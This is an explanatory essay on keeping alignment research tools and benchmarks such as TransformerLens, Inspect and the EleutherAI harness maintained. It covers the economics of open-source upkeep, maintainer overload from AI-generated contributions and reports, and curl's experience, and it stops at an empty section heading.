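# Keeping alignment research tools and datasets alive: lessons from open-source software

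## What alignment research infrastructure is and what upkeep involves

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Alignment research infrastructure is the software libraries, evaluation harnesses, benchmarks and datasets that many of these researchers share. Most of it is open source, so anyone may download, use and change the published code or data for free. This infrastructure needs upkeep, which means keeping it working as AI models and the software around it change. Open-source projects had trouble getting enough upkeep long before alignment researchers began to publish tools.

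### The shared tools

TransformerLens is a library (code that other programs call on) that loads an open language model and lets a researcher record or alter its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces an answer. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is a framework for building repeatable, multi-step tests of AI models and scoring the results. Its companion repository, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 evaluations, which AISI describes as ready to run on any model. Petri, from the AI company Anthropic, uses one AI agent to probe a target model in simulated conversations and a second model to score the transcripts. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, is software that tests AI models on more than 60 academic benchmarks and records the scores in a standard way. TruthfulQA is a safety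 benchmark with a fixed set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from a model.

Researchers share tools and datasets because making them is slow. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found many open tools for running and training models but hardly any for looking inside them. JJ Allaire, the creator of Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each kept their own code for the same benchmarks, so they duplicated work and nobody outside checked the code. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, replaced its internal framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. Sharing Inspect saves these groups work, but a fault in it now affects all of them.

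### From a bug report to a release

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing software. Users report faults, ask questions and request features by filing issues on the project's public tracker. Anyone can propose a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. Maintainers are responsible for keeping the project working, whether or not they are paid. From time to time they bundle the accepted changes into a release, a numbered version that users install.

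A dependency is software that other software needs to run. For example, AISI's instructions for Inspect require researchers to install OpenAI's package to test OpenAI models and Anthropic's package to test Anthropic models. Dependencies have their own releases, and some are breaking, which means they remove or change something that other people's code relies on. Under a convention called semantic versioning, developers warn of a breaking release by raising the first number in the version. Jonah Larson, the main maintainer of TransformerLens since February 2026, followed this convention when he released version 3.0 that April. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new version drops two features deprecated since version 2.0. Deprecating a feature means announcing that people should stop using it, ideally with a reason and a replacement.

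### A year without new features

Between August 2025 and May 2026, the maintainers of the EleutherAI harness put out several releases. They added many benchmarks and features, and the other changes they made give a fair picture of upkeep.

The harness reads most open models through Transformers, a Hugging Face library whose developers add new architectures (neural network designs) as AI companies publish them. They added Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, for example, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The harness can therefore often run a new model without extra work. Ministral-3, however, needed an adapter, which is code that translates between the model and the harness. A first-time contributor wrote it, and *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, lists it among the changes in version 0.4.10.

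The same event creates much more work for an interpretability library, because the library needs access to the model's internals. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens developers rebuilt every architecture in a single shared implementation. Interpretability code written once then worked on every supported model, but any difference between the rebuilt model and the original was a likely source of bugs. Larson writes that support fell behind the field and requests for particular models piled up on the issue tracker. Researchers whose model was missing could study an older one or build their own tools. Version 3.0 wraps the original model and needs only an adapter for each architecture, which expanded support from roughly two dozen model families to 48 architectures. Larson is also working on a tool that has Anthropic's model Claude draft the adapters. Someone must still check each adapter against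 the original model, and the release includes tests for this.

Maintainers have to update a tool when a model provider changes its API, the format in which a program sends requests to the company's servers and reads the replies. Researchers can reach most commercial models only through an API. Contributors to the harness repaired a mismatch with Anthropic's API in the August 2025 release, and in version 0.4.10 they fixed the way the harness matched up Anthropic's chat models. Safety CLI's *inspect ai*, a copy of Inspect's change log, lists two consecutive Inspect releases that adapted to two consecutive versions of Google's package, the second of them also to a new Mistral format. If nobody does this work, the researcher's run stops with an error, perhaps before the first question, so the failure is at least easy to notice.

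The harness uses `datasets`, a Hugging Face library, to fetch benchmark questions. Many older benchmarks came with a loading script, a small program that arranged the data on the user's machine. Version 4.0.0 of `datasets` then ended support for these scripts, so benchmarks that relied on them stopped loading. The harness's maintainers responded with a pin, which restricts installation to versions below 4.0.0. EleutherAI (2025) called the pin temporary in its release notes of 4 August. The old version gets no further improvements, and it may clash with other packages that require the new one. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user whose own script had stopped working got the same advice to go back a version, with a warning that a second package might need downgrading too.

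The lasting repair is to convert the benchmarks' datasets to a standard file format, one at a time. One example is GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents that is also in Inspect Evals. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, a user called NelsonGc reported that the new version of the library could not load GAIA. Someone on the dataset's side replied that they had not had time to change it and didn't "have the bandwidth at the moment", but would welcome a pull request. Another user converted the files and opened one. That user also had to work out how people would still get at the attachments, because GAIA mixes PDFs, images and spreadsheets, which the library could not load automatically from a single column. The discussion was then closed. Although GAIA had a steward, a person answerable for it over time, it still depended on another user to make the repair.

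Some dependency work is smaller but constant. When a dataset moves to a new address, someone has to find and update every reference to the old one. When the AI company Cohere's research group changed its account name from CohereForAI to CohereLabs, a contributor replaced the name throughout the harness. Other contributors repaired the addresses of TruthfulQA and of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Contributors also have to handle security problems. In 2025, one dealt with a third-party component in the harness's automatic checks that attackers had compromised, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*.

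Meanwhile users filed issues. On 1 September 2025 the harness had 628 open items on GitHub, by ecosyste.ms' count, and GitHub includes pull requests in that figure. Some such items are questions with a one-line answer. Others describe faults that give no error at all, and these are the ones that ought to worry a researcher. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list several in the notes to version 0.4.12, from May 2026:

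- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the harness had corrupted answers that contained brackets, including mathematical expressions.
- On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, it had kept the marker for the blank and dropped the body of the question.
- A function for reporting the median of a set of scores had returned an arbitrary one of them.

In each case the run could finish and print a believable number. A researcher comparing two models, or a reader of the resulting paper, would have had little reason to doubt it. Sutawika and colleagues do not estimate how many published scores these faults affected.

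### Building, upkeep and the licence

All of this work let people keep doing what they could already do the year before. Unlike building a tool, which a builder can finish, upkeep lasts as long as anyone uses the tool and something around it changes. Accommodating existing users adds to the work. Larson kept the old names for parts of TransformerLens working in version 3.0 so that researchers' notebooks would still run, and warned that he may remove them in version 4.0 because "aliases have a real maintenance cost". Even careful upkeep can surprise users. Version 3.0 no longer adjusts a model's weights when it loads them, so a researcher who repeats an old analysis may see different internal numbers unless they switch on a compatibility mode.

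A licence sets out what others may do with a tool. The harness has the MIT licence, one of the most permissive, which lets anyone copy, change, republish or sell the code but provides it "as is", with no warranty. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025), written after a workshop of 24 scholars and practitioners, notes that such disclaimers void any accountability to anyone, though users still expect the software to be usable. The researcher Nadia Eghbal said on a podcast that "Someone has to continue taking care of" the code, though the term "open source" covers how people may distribute it and reveals little about how they produce it (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022, *Learning from Open Source Communities*).

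The licence does guarantee the right to fork, that is, to take an independent copy and develop it further. This matters when a maintainer disappears or refuses a change. For instance, lmms-eval began as a fork of the EleutherAI harness and became a tool for models that handle images as well as text. But whoever forks a tool also takes on its upkeep. The harness has 2,670 forks on GitHub, but that count is a poor guide to how many independent versions are being developed, since people also make a fork just to prepare a pull request. A tool can also stay free to copy long after anyone has stopped maintaining it. An old copy of TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* still has instructions for installing PySvelte, a library for drawing charts of model internals, beside a note that PySvelte is unmaintained and good only as a backup.

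### How upkeep became a subject of study

Eghbal did much to turn these complaints into a research topic. While working in venture capital, she saw large sums go to software companies whose products relied on free code. She assumed that this code was well supported until its maintainers told her otherwise. In 2016 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, published her findings in *Roads and Bridges*. Eghbal argued that open-source code is infrastructure that anyone may use, and that it needs regular maintenance as a bridge does. Over half of US government spending on transport and water infrastructure goes to maintenance, she wrote, but software had nothing comparable. Her main example was OpenSSL, the encryption software behind two-thirds of web servers, which had one full-time developer when engineers found the Heartbleed bug in it in 2014. The Ford Foundation's *every day we rely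 on digital infrastructure built by volunteers* gives another example. In 2013 a serious security flaw in RubyGems, a site that distributes code to companies, went unfixed until the weekend because all its maintainers had day jobs. In 2018 Ford and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation together funded thirteen projects on how people build and sustain such software, according to the Ford Foundation's *Critical Digital Infrastructure Research*. Governments took longer to adopt the idea. The blog post *taking roads and bridges literally* (2026) describes officials from a dozen governments calling open source critical infrastructure at UN Open Source Week, ten years after Eghbal's report.

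Eghbal's book *Working in Public* (2020) looks more closely at the people. According to Reboot's *New Event*, its first half covers how developers make software, and its second half, which she considers more important, covers how they maintain it. She sorts projects by whether they have many or few contributors and many or few users. A federation, such as Linux, has many of both. A club, such as a Python library for astrophysicists, has many contributors for its size but few other users. A toy has few of either. In a stadium, one or two developers serve many users, and the developers' attention runs short. Eghbal calls stadiums the most overlooked type because they are newer. The EleutherAI harness does not fit neatly into any of the four types. Twenty people made their first contribution in the August 2025 release, which looks like a federation, but one developer, Baber Abbasi, wrote 16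 of its 48 listed changes, including the pin on `datasets`.

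## Why shared research tools get too little upkeep

Anyone who installed the August 2025 release of the EleutherAI harness benefited from Abbasi's pin on `datasets`, whether or not they had ever helped the project. Economists call openly licensed code like this a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily keep users out. A maintainer's attention, however, is a common-pool resource, since each request uses some of it up. Economists expect people to pay too little for public goods, even when everyone would gain from paying.

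### One benefit, many users

A team deciding whether to buy a laptop compares the price with the laptop's value to that team. With a public good, every user gets the same unit at once, so another unit is worth providing as long as its value to all users added together (the sum of their marginal benefits) exceeds what it costs to provide (the marginal cost). This rule is called the Samuelson condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson, who put it into mathematical form in 1954. He traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

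Suppose 200 research teams use an interpretability library, and each gains $500 a month from having it maintained. Upkeep takes 20 days of a maintainer's time each month and costs $10,000. The total benefit is $100,000, ten times the cost, but no team would pay more than the $500 it gains. If every team paid $50, they would cover the cost and each be $450 better off. But a team that paid nothing while the others paid would be $500 better off, so each team would rather let the others pay.

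The same problem arises with smaller amounts of upkeep. One day of the maintainer's time costs $500 and is worth $5,000 to all the teams together but only $25 to the average team, so no team acting alone would buy even a single day. Later days are worth less, because a sensible maintainer does the urgent repairs first. Under the Samuelson condition, the teams should stop adding days once the next one is worth only $500 to all of them together, or an average of $2.50 each.

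A compulsory fee would raise the money but drive away some people who benefit from the library. A student who gains $20 a month from it would stop using it rather than pay $50, even though the student's use costs nothing. Under an open licence, users who dislike the fee can also share a free copy.

Adding up benefits in dollars has its own weakness, because people with more money can offer more. In *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) considers two people, one of whom cares more about a public good. The right amount to spend on it is three-fifths of their joint wealth if their private incomes are equal, and more if the keener person has more of the money. Likewise, a large AI company might offer far more for an adapter than a graduate student who needs a different one just as badly. Total offers are therefore a poor guide to which repair would help research most.

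### Waiting for someone else to fix it

Many upkeep jobs are small enough for one person, such as converting GAIA's files. These jobs don't require users to pool money, but each user may still wait for someone else to do them. Diekmann (1985), *Volunteer's Dilemma*, models this situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for the whole group, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

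When N users have the same bug, any of them can fix it with effort c, and each gains b once it is fixed, where b is larger than c. A user who fixes it gets b − c, while a user who waits gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 users fixes it and nothing otherwise. Each user therefore does better by fixing the bug if everyone else waits, and by waiting if anyone else fixes it.

Now suppose that the users cannot coordinate, and each acts with the same probability p. For this to be an equilibrium, acting and waiting must be equally attractive:

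b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

So (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that all N users wait is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If a fix costs a fifth of what it is worth to each user, then c/b = 0.2 and the results are as follows.

| Users | Chance that a given user acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 20% |

More users can therefore mean less upkeep. Each new user is another possible volunteer but also gives everyone else a reason to hold back, and in this model the second effect is larger. If 30 such bugs appear in a month, two users leave about one unfixed and ten users leave five. Going from ten users to 200 adds little to the problem, and by then the effort a fix takes matters more. With ten users, halving that effort cuts the chance that nobody acts from 17% to about 8%. Good tests and clear instructions for contributors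 reduce the effort, and Larson's tool for drafting TransformerLens adapters might too.

Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although the formula predicts that about half of them would have none at the low cost and nearly 80% would have none at the high cost. Of the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the low cost and 41% at the high cost. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were again more likely to have at least one volunteer.

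The model leaves out people who like to help. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus and asked whether anyone would give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky one. Each member could offer at once, later, at the last moment or not at all. Between 15% and 36% acted as if they wanted to be the one to help, even if others were willing. The share was highest when helping cost less and the experimenters announced the helpers' names. If 15% of a tool's users are like this, a group of ten has about a 20% chance of containing none of them, and a group of 50 has almost no chance. Large groups would then be likely to get help, which fits the experiments better than Diekmann's formula does.

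Bergstrom and colleagues add that such people solve the problem unless many must take part. One fix needs one person, but years of upkeep need either a long series of volunteers or the same volunteer again and again. Subjects in the experiments also gave up only a few euros or dollars with a click, and anyone in the group could do it as well as anyone else. A repair to an evaluation harness, however, may take days and require knowledge of the code. Only a maintainer can then accept the repair, so there may be just one or two possible volunteers for reviewing, no matter how many people use the tool.

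Users of a real project can also talk to each other, which Diekmann's basic game doesn't allow. Someone can write "I'll take this one" on the issue tracker, and the others can leave it to them. The game has equilibria of this kind too, in which one person always acts and everyone else always waits. These are efficient because the work gets done only once. The same pattern occurs in a project with a single maintainer and many users who have learned to rely on that person.

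### When one gift replaces another

Larger jobs need money or staff time, often from several organisations, and how much one gives may depend on how much the others give. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analysed a model in which each person divides their wealth between private spending and a public good, taking other people's gifts as fixed. They showed that small transfers of wealth among the givers leave the total supply of the public good unchanged.

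Suppose two labs each have $9,000 a month to spend on tools. Each gives to a shared library until the library's total income equals what the lab has left for its own tools. So each lab gives $3,000 and keeps $6,000, and the library receives $6,000. Now a funder collects $1,000 from each lab and passes it to the library. Each lab cuts its own gift to $2,000, and the library still receives $6,000. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this effect, called complete crowding out, among the results that startled economists at the time.

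An outside grant does better, but it raises the library's funding by less than its full amount. If a foundation gives the library $3,000, each lab again cuts its gift to $2,000. The library ends up with $7,000, so the grant has added only $1,000. The labs have in effect spent the other $2,000 on their own tools. If they had been giving nothing, the whole grant would have gone to extra upkeep. On this model, a funder worried about crowding out should check who already supports a tool, because a grant to a neglected one is less likely to displace other funding.

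When the model has many potential givers, only the richest contributes. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews work by the economist James Andreoni showing this. Inspect comes fairly close to this case, since a government institute builds it for its own testing and many smaller organisations use it for free. But a lone sponsor has reason to stop once further work is no longer worth the cost to itself, even if the other users would still gain from more. Faias and colleagues also describe how everyone could benefit if each non-giver handed the giver a dollar. The giver would spend part of the money on the public good, and the increase may be worth more than a dollar to each non-giver. However, the non-givers would have to agree to do this together, which is the original difficulty.

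Few economists take complete crowding out literally. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, calls the pure model's predictions "very extreme and implausible". People who get satisfaction from giving itself, as well as from the good it provides, do not treat someone else's gift as a perfect substitute for their own, so they cut back by less. Some evidence from software also suggests that crowding out is incomplete. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, compared four projects that received German public money with similar unfunded ones, and found that the money increased code changes and pull requests but did not significantly change the number of contributors. Activity would not have risen if existing contributors had withdrawn as much work as the grants paid for.

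### Why people contribute anyway

People write a lot of open-source software even though each of them could wait for someone else to do it. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that ordinary economics can explain much of what contributors do. Programmers give up time, but they may fix a problem in software they use, and they may later gain job offers and the respect of other programmers. These later rewards are a stronger incentive when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a clear difference to the result, and when the result reveals something about the programmer's talent. Companies may also contribute because, for example, they sell a product or service that is more valuable when the free software works well.

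All of these motives apply to alignment tools. METR has a reason to report and repair faults in Inspect because its own platform runs on it. A model company that wants researchers to test its newest model has a reason to help a harness support that model. But these motives cover upkeep unevenly. Self-interested users fix the bugs that affect them, and stop when they move to another project. People who want a reputation favour work that others notice. A new feature is announced with a name attached, but a maintainer who prevents a breakage has nothing to show for it, and a careful reviewer improves a pull request that carries somebody else's name.

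The shortage of upkeep is worse in research because researchers get credit mainly through papers. A researcher with a free month can build a new benchmark and write a paper about it, or repair an old one and get a line in the release notes. The paper can collect citations for years, but they credit the people on its author list, not a maintainer who later gets the data loading again. The new benchmark also needs upkeep, so this incentive creates more maintenance work while drawing people away from doing it.

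Counting code contributions would correct only part of this because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, it leaves out the effort of reviewing. Their workshop discussed open-source maintenance as a possible career, and participants named some rewards besides money, including friends, feedback and a long-term future. They left open the research questions of how to fund such a career reliably and how to reduce maintainers' workload. A project can publish its releases with a list of authors so that others can cite the software, but this helps a maintainer's career only if employers and grant committees count those citations. The problem is probably smaller at organisations that hire engineers to look after tools, because upkeep can be part of their job description even if it earns no citations.

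### What open source is worth

The 200-team example used invented benefits. Real benefits are hard to observe because users of a free product never reveal what they would have paid for it. In their 2024 working paper "The Value of Open Source Software", Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to estimate them for open source as a whole. They identified packages that companies and websites use widely, used the amount of code in each to estimate the labour needed to write it again, and valued that labour at programmers' wages.

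Recreating the whole collection of open-source packages once would cost an estimated $4.15 billion. If every firm had to write its own replacement for each package it uses, the estimated cost would be $8.8 trillion. Willison (2024) quotes both figures, along with the finding that firms would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. The larger figure depends on assumptions such as wages, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

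The value to users is about 2,100 times the replacement cost. This is the same kind of gap as in the library example, where the teams counted the cost once and the benefit 200 times. But the $8.8 trillion overstates what firms would pay. If a package disappeared, many of them would buy a commercial product, share the cost of a new one or do without, and each of these would cost less than writing it alone. *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) calls the working paper fundamentally flawed and notes that the Linux Foundation, which has an interest in the subject, sponsored it. Tidelift's *Eight trillion dollars* cites the $8.8 trillion alongside an earlier estimate that open source adds €65 billion to €95 billion to the European Union's GDP. The earlier estimate is an annual contribution to one region's economy, so the two can't be compared directly, but it is much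 more modest and still implies that open source is worth a great deal.

The $4.15 billion is also less useful for thinking about upkeep, because it is the cost of writing the existing code once and doesn't include the yearly cost of keeping that code working. The finding that 5% of developers created 96% of the value to users is more useful. If that is even roughly right, a fairly small amount of upkeep on the right packages protects most of the benefit.

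### Are neglected tools simply worth little?

A lack of maintainers sometimes does mean that a tool doesn't matter much. PySvelte's users had something better to move to, and the Samuelson condition doesn't justify maintaining every tool that somebody once found useful. If the imaginary library is worth $500 a month to each team, it needs 20 teams to justify its upkeep of $10,000 a month. If only 15 use it, upkeep costs more than it is worth and the maintainer should work on something else.

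Neglect is weak evidence that a tool has little value, because what each team will pay for upkeep depends only on its own gain. If each team acted alone, a library with 200 users and a library with two would both go without a maintainer, even though upkeep is worth $100,000 a month to the first library's users and $1,000 a month to the second's. *Open Source Software* (Johnson, 2002) models programmers deciding whether to write an improvement that everyone will share, and uses the model to explain why some useful programs never get written.

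Important software is sometimes neglected, as OpenSSL was before Heartbleed. Domenech Burin gives the example of log4j, a component with a serious vulnerability, found by engineers in 2021, that put services from Twitter to Minecraft at risk. We can't tell from these cases how often important software is neglected, because people looked into the upkeep of these projects only after something had gone wrong. To find out, researchers have to compare importance with upkeep across many projects. They call the gap between the two underproduction.

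The sceptic's better point is that upkeep is worth only the difference it makes, which may be far less than the value of the tool. The next repair to a very valuable tool may be worth almost nothing, and users can often switch to another tool if it fails. But users of research tools may underestimate the difference upkeep makes, because they have to notice a fault before they can want it fixed. For example, a researcher who trusted the harness's GPQA scores before May 2026 would have offered nothing for the repair.

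## How user demand overloads maintainers

When users notice a fault, many report it or send a fix, and a maintainer has to read what they send. A project can therefore fall behind even when it has plenty of willing helpers.

### The maintainer's queue

Suppose contributors send a library 40 pull requests a week, and its only maintainer needs 20 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 13.3 hours a week. If the maintainer has only 10 hours, they can review 30, so the backlog grows by 10 a week, or about 520 a year.

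If a quarter of the pull requests are poor and a perfect filter removes them before anyone looks, the other 30 take exactly 10 hours. The backlog stops growing, but the maintainer has no time left to answer issues, update dependencies or repair anything. Real filtering also takes time. If the maintainer spends five minutes recognising and rejecting each of the 10 poor pull requests, the 50 minutes lost make the backlog grow again by about 130 a year.

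Even 30 a week is too many in practice, because pull requests arrive unevenly and a maintainer can't use a quiet week to review work that hasn't been sent yet. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from submission to finished review is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where μ is the number of pull requests the maintainer can review in a week and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 30, the average times are as follows.

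| Pull requests a week | Share of review time in use | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | half a day |
| 24 | 80% | 1.2 days |
| 27 | 90% | 2.3 days |
| 29 | 97% | 7 days |
| 30 or more | 100% | keeps growing |

When pull requests rise from 24 to 29 a week, the work grows by about a fifth and the wait becomes six times as long. A maintainer who wants to reply quickly therefore needs spare hours, which may look like waste to whoever is paying.

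Real backlogs don't grow forever, because some contributors give up, including some who may have had good fixes. Delays also create work, because the code changes in the meantime and an old pull request may need rewriting and a second review.

### What is known about burnout

*Is AI killing open source software*, on Stormy's Corner, gives the best-known figures on maintainer burnout: 60% of maintainers are unpaid, 60% have considered quitting and 44% cite burnout. These figures match a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers. In that survey, the 60% who had considered quitting includes people who had already quit a project. Tidelift's 2023 survey of nearly 300 maintainers found similar results.

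Maintainers chose whether to answer these surveys, so the percentages may be too high or too low for maintainers in general. Those who are angry about unpaid work have more reason to respond, while those who are exhausted may ignore the survey, and those who left years ago probably never see it. Similar results two years in a row don't rule out this bias, because similar people may have answered each time. The surveys also can't show whether a long queue caused the burnout, or how many of the maintainers who consider quitting actually quit.

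Miranda Heath's 2025 report *Burnout in Open Source* identifies six causes of burnout: difficulty getting paid, workload, upkeep that feels unrewarding, toxic behaviour from users, an excessive sense of responsibility, and pressure to prove oneself. Heath drew on earlier research, interviews with developers and maintainers' public writing. This kind of study can explain how people burn out but can't estimate how many do. Her findings suggest that shortening the queue of user requests would address only some of the causes.

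Many people also leave for reasons unrelated to overload. In *Why Do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (2019), Courtney Miller and colleagues studied established contributors who had stopped contributing. The most common reason was a transition, such as changing jobs or leaving academia. Nearly all graduate students who build alignment tools will go through one, so a project can lose its maintainer even if few user requests are waiting.

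### AI-generated contributions

Generative AI lets people write code and bug reports faster, so maintainers receive more of them. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Fifty-nine percent of the maintainers said contributions had increased. Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work.

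The figures were worse for projects with more than 50 contributors. Of their maintainers, 69% reported more contributions and 64% said reviews now took longer, while the estimate for slop was 31%. Burnout was their top concern, at 63%, slightly ahead of the quality of contributions. Hilary Carter, the foundation's head of research, writes in a post of the same title that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean but lack coherence or proper testing.

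This survey was self-selected too. Rudra (2026) reports in *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI* that the foundation recruited people through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the study. The Linux Foundation also offered respondents a discount on its training courses. Rudra adds that the 25% is an estimate by 111 respondents, not a count of pull requests. The foundation nonetheless writes on the report's web page that "1 in 4 incoming pull requests are low-quality". The survey is weaker evidence for the amount of slop maintainers receive than for the claim that many of them feel under more pressure.

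AI also saves reviewers time, though perhaps not enough. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents who use AI estimate it saves them about half of their coding time and more than 40% of their reviewing time. Suppose the contributors in the example above work the same hours as before and send twice as many pull requests, so the maintainer gets 80 a week. Even if each review takes 12 minutes rather than 20, reviewing them all takes 16 hours, up from 13.3. Contributors may not spend all the time they save on more pull requests, and AI agents may eventually do much of the upkeep themselves. But faster reviewing shortens the queue only if it outpaces the growth in submissions.

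Of the 119 respondents who answered a question about AI policy, 35% said their project formally permits AI use and 10% said it bans AI contributions. The rest had no policy, though some planned one. About a quarter of projects had no way of checking AI-assisted work.

### When the reports are good: curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and estimates that it has 30 billion installations. In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week, as Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers handled them. Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

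Most of these reports identified no security problem, and some described problems that AI had invented. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) includes one example in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. At the time, curl paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit anything plausible. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg required reporters to declare any AI use, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and tried public shaming, which helped a little. On 1 February 2026, curl ended the bounty.

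The reports improved in March. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15–16% of reports identified a confirmed vulnerability, a rate at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became common. Many more than before described an ordinary bug. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted the money, but it can't be the whole explanation. Developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. This was an informal poll on social media, but it points to better AI tools as the main cause. Skilled users had got good results even earlier. According to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Stenberg praised one researcher's AI-assisted bug finding in October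 2025.

Better reports made the overload worse. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and for the first time his wife raised concerns about his hours. He explained that the list of possible security problems grew when the team handled reports more slowly than they arrived, and that having that list out of control "takes a mental toll". Reports also came in bursts. Stenberg's weekly message of 18 May 2026 mentions 18 in 24 hours, on a public holiday, as many as would have come in two months two years earlier.

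The curl project received about 10 security reports a day in one week of October, according to Stenberg's message of 24 October 2026. Even at three hours each, 70 reports would take 210 hours, which is more than five full-time people work in a week. According to Stenberg's slides, the better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can close an invented report once it is clearly made up, but has to understand a plausible one, decide whether it affects security and check the fix.

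Curl can't simply discard them. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users, and some of the developers also sell support contracts that require secure releases. The team has tried three other things:

- In July 2026 it accepted no security reports at all. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The break gave people rest, but it could not stop reports from arriving afterwards.
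- In October it limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Contributors now have to finish one piece of work before sending more, so some of the waiting happens on their side.
- Since 26 October it has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that each report will take as much work as before, but hopes more people will share it. The cost is that attackers can see these flaws before a fixed version is out.

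A HAProxy developer, commenting on *High-Quality Chaos*, suggested that AI tools are working through a stock of old bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports later. Stenberg thought reports could plateau within a few years but noted that developers keep adding new flaws. There was no sign of a plateau in November, when an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the service rated 44 of them low severity.

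Evaluation harnesses are less tempting to people who look for security holes, but AI agents can search a harness's scoring code for mistakes just as easily. Researchers would benefit if these searches caught silent faults like the corrupted GPQA answers. Someone would still have to check each report, and most alignment tools have far fewer experienced maintainers than curl, which has seven.

### Inspect Evals

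Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for AISI's Inspect framework, has gone through a similar overload. It began as a joint project of AISI, the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* dates its start to May 2024, when it was a set of examples, and Arcadia dates the official launch to that November. The collection had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 90 by September. By May 2026 it had over 120, containing more than 200 tasks in total.

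Part of this growth was deliberate. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one manager and five to ten engineers, to turn published benchmarks into Inspect evaluations. Open Philanthropy funded the cohorts' coordination, and AISI paid for development and maintenance. The cohorts were a good way to get evaluations written, but each evaluation needed upkeep long after the five weeks were over.

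Reviewing an evaluation also took far longer than the 20 minutes in the example. Automated tests caught basic faults. Reviewers then read logs by hand to make sure that a model or a person could complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look weak. They also ran leading models on part of the benchmark, compared the scores with the original authors' results, and investigated any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, Abbas and colleagues write, because authors often don't publish their exact settings. When someone changed an evaluation, reviewers had to restart the manual tests.

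To save money, contributors often tested only a random 10–20% of the questions, or spent at most $100. This makes false alarms likely. If a model gets half the questions right, its score on a random 100 of them has a standard error of five percentage points. Even a perfect copy of the benchmark would then differ from the original score by more than five points about a third of the time, and somebody would have to find out why.

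### Who paid for Inspect Evals

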